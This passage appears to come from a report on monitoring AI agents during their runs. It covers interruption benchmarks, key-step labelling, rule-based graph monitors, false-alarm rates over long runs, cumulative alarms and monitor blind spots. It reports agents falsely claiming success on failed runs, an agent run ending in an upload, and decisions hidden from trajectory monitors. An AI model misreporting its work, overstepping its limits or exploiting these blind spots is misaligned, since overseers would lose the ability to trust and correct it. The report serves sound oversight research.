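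Of the 16 models tested, GPT-4o did best, interrupting at the right time in 40.74% of runs. It interrupted before any sign of risk in 31.08% and too late in 0.70%. On average, the models stopped 46.61% of runs too early. Sun and colleagues traced much of this early stopping to alarming words. When they replaced those words with neutral ones, the open-weight models largely lost their ability to interrupt in time, while the leading closed models declined less.

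Because most of the 16 models are older, the rates are weak evidence of how well the best monitors of late 2026 perform. Every run in *PASTABench* leads to a hazard, so the benchmark can't measure how many harmless runs a monitor would stop. A monitor that interrupts before the first sign of risk would probably stop many.

### Learning where a run went wrong

Developers who train a monitor on partial runs usually label every part of a failed run "failure", including early steps that were correct. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, instead looked for the key step, the first serious error that the agent never corrected and that contributed to the failure. They counted everything before it as on track.

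In one run, a web agent had to set a due date in January 2030. At step eight, it clicked the button for the previous month instead of opening the list of years. It repeated the click, closed the calendar by choosing a day, and then cycled among the same three elements for fourteen steps. Under key-step labelling, the first seven steps are good examples and the rest are bad ones.

The monitor uses 31 simple measures from the log, including repeated actions, loops and page errors. It also prompts the agent ten times at each step to state its intention, its next action and the change it expects, and measures how well the answers agree. A logistic regression turns both sets of inputs into a risk between 0 and 1, and the agent stops when the risk passes a threshold.

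With the threshold at 0.5, monitors trained on final outcomes stopped 87% to 93% of successful runs. Training on key-step labels instead reduced this to about 28%. Part of the drop may be because key-step labels mark fewer examples as failing, which would lower scores in general. A fairer test of usefulness is how many failures the monitors catch when false alarms are capped. When they could stop at most 5% of successful runs, the best monitors caught 24.2% of failures on one benchmark and 22.6% on the other. With a 20% limit, they caught about 44% on both.

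Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the key steps, and in a check on 150 runs, 80% of its choices were within one step of a human's. A stop counts as a detection only at or after the key step, so the results measure how well the monitor detects an error that has already happened, not whether it can predict one.

### Fixed rules on a graph of actions

Some monitors don't use a language model to judge the run. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) presents LivePlan, which checks a coding agent's next action before the action runs. LivePlan adds the action to a graph in which each node is a distinct action and the arrows show the order of the actions. It also keeps a list of the phases of work, such as finding the bug, reproducing it, editing the code and validating the fix.

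LivePlan then uses fixed rules to detect patterns. An arrow back to an earlier node means the agent has repeated an action, and several trips around the same loop suggest it is stuck. A missing phase means the agent has skipped part of the plan. If the agent edits code and tries to submit it without testing it, LivePlan blocks the submission and gives the agent its next step. For less serious problems, such as a long search through the files, LivePlan adds advice but lets the agent continue. It calls a language model only to write advice after a rule has fired, and doesn't do so for every alarm.

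Liu and colleagues separate these jobs because asking a model for corrections encourages it to find something to correct. In one run, an adviser that reviewed the work every five steps told the agent to keep exploring just after the agent had opened the file with the bug. On a hard set of software problems, DeepSeek-V3 solved 21.76% alone, 28.79% with a periodic adviser and 34.09% with LivePlan. Across all models and benchmarks tested, LivePlan raised the success rate by an average of 9.9 percentage points and cost about $0.08 more per problem.

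The rules always give the same result for the same run, and a user can inspect them. But they check only the structure of the run. If the bill-paying agent searches the mailbox, opens a message, updates the address book and pays, its graph has no loops and no missing phase, even if it pays the wrong account.

### False alarms over a long run

A false-alarm rate that looks small for one step can be large for a run. If a monitor wrongly flags a harmless step with probability a, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

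1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

| False alarms per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,881 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 84.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 17.1% |

The last column uses the length of the Mythos 5 run. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 10% over a harmless run of that length, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one step in 18,000.

Harmful runs are rare, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a company has 10,000 runs of 100 steps each, and its monitor catches 90 of the 100 harmful runs. If the false alarm rate is 0.1% per step, the monitor also flags about 943 of the 9,900 harmless runs, so only 8.7% of the flagged runs are harmful. At 1% per step, it flags about 6,276 harmless runs, and the share falls to 1.4%.

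In practice, a monitor's errors aren't independent. One odd but harmless file may trigger an alarm at every step that mentions it, so the same number of false alarms can fall on far fewer runs. An operator therefore can't derive the false alarm rate for whole runs from a test on single actions, and has to measure it on complete harmless runs.

Standard corrections for repeated testing don't apply directly, because nobody knows in advance how many steps a run will take. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) addresses this by limiting the chance of at least one false alarm within a moving window. The chance of a false alarm still grows with the length of the run. With a 5% limit per 100-step window, a run of 1,000 steps can have about a 40% chance of a false alarm if its ten separate windows are independent.

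Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, set a budget for the whole run instead. Their monitor follows an agent that operates a desktop computer. At each step, it combines six signals into a score Sₜ. They include the amount of text the agent writes, unexpected changes on the screen, and phrases such as "going in circles" in the agent's reasoning. It then adds up the evidence:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5)

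The total starts at 0, and the alarm sounds when it reaches a threshold. If the scores are 0.2, 1.5, 1.0, 0.1 and 2.0, the totals are 0, 1.0, 1.5, 1.1 and 2.6. With a threshold of 2.5, the alarm sounds at the fifth step. One strange step is seldom enough to set off the alarm, and ordinary steps lower the total.

Kumar and colleagues choose the threshold using successful runs held out from the monitor's training. They start with a strict threshold and loosen it as long as they can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate stays within a set limit. When the limit was 10% of successful runs, the alarm sounded in 6.6% of them and caught 42.3% of failures. With a 20% limit, it caught 56% of failures, compared with 38% for an alarm based only on how much text the agent had written.

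The guarantee covers false alarms on runs like those used to set the threshold, but not how many failures the monitor will catch. An operator has to reset the threshold when the agent or its tasks change. Kumar and colleagues found the monitor weak at catching fast, quiet failures and mistaken beliefs, and a wrong payment to the plumber would involve both.

### Warning time, cost and context

The alarm in *CURA* came a median of 31 steps before the end of the failed runs it caught. That leaves time to help a struggling agent. The agents seldom asked for help themselves, since 64 of the 71 failed runs ended with a claim of success. But the figure counts steps to the end of the run, so an alarm can come early by this measure and still come after the damage. If an agent deletes the wrong files at step 20 and continues to step 60, an alarm at step 29 comes 31 steps before the end but nine steps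 after the deletion.

Checking a run more often gives more warning but takes more computation. Suppose a run has 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the log. A language model that reads the finished log once processes 100,000 tokens. If it rereads the whole log after each step, it processes 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 5 million. Storing the computation for text it has already read reduces the work, and a readout such as TACIT can score each new step as the text arrives. Pan and colleagues' repeated questions add ten calls to the agent at every step, while their measures from the log require no extra calls.

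A check that takes little compute can determine when to use a method that takes more. In *CURA*, handing the runs flagged by an alarm to a stronger planning model raised the number of tasks solved from 290 to 305 out of 361. With perfect knowledge of which runs would fail, using the same model would have raised it to 313.

Long runs may also exceed what the monitor can read. Feng and colleagues limited their monitors to 32,768 tokens, and Storf and colleagues had to drop runs of more than 24,000 tokens when they fine-tuned an open-weight monitor. A monitor can read a summary instead, but summaries tend to omit the user's prohibitions, which the monitor needs in order to recognise a violation. The monitor should at least receive the original instructions and a record of what the agent still has to do, such as deleting temporary files.

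### Early decisions outside the record

A monitor that reads every step still can't see a genuine invoice that the agent's search ranked below the cut-off, or the weak evidence behind a rule stored in an earlier run. If the agent starts every run with the same bad search, a monitor trained on those runs would learn to treat that search as ordinary. Monitors that look for loops, hesitation or unusual effort also tend to miss an agent that is confidently wrong, because its run looks ordinary too.

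A trajectory monitor also cannot detect a choice that exists only in the network's activations. Simulating the agent's next calls can expose some of these choices, but only if the agent acts on them within the simulated calls. In the Mythos 5 run, a simulation of the ten calls after the model chose its plan would have ended long before the upload.
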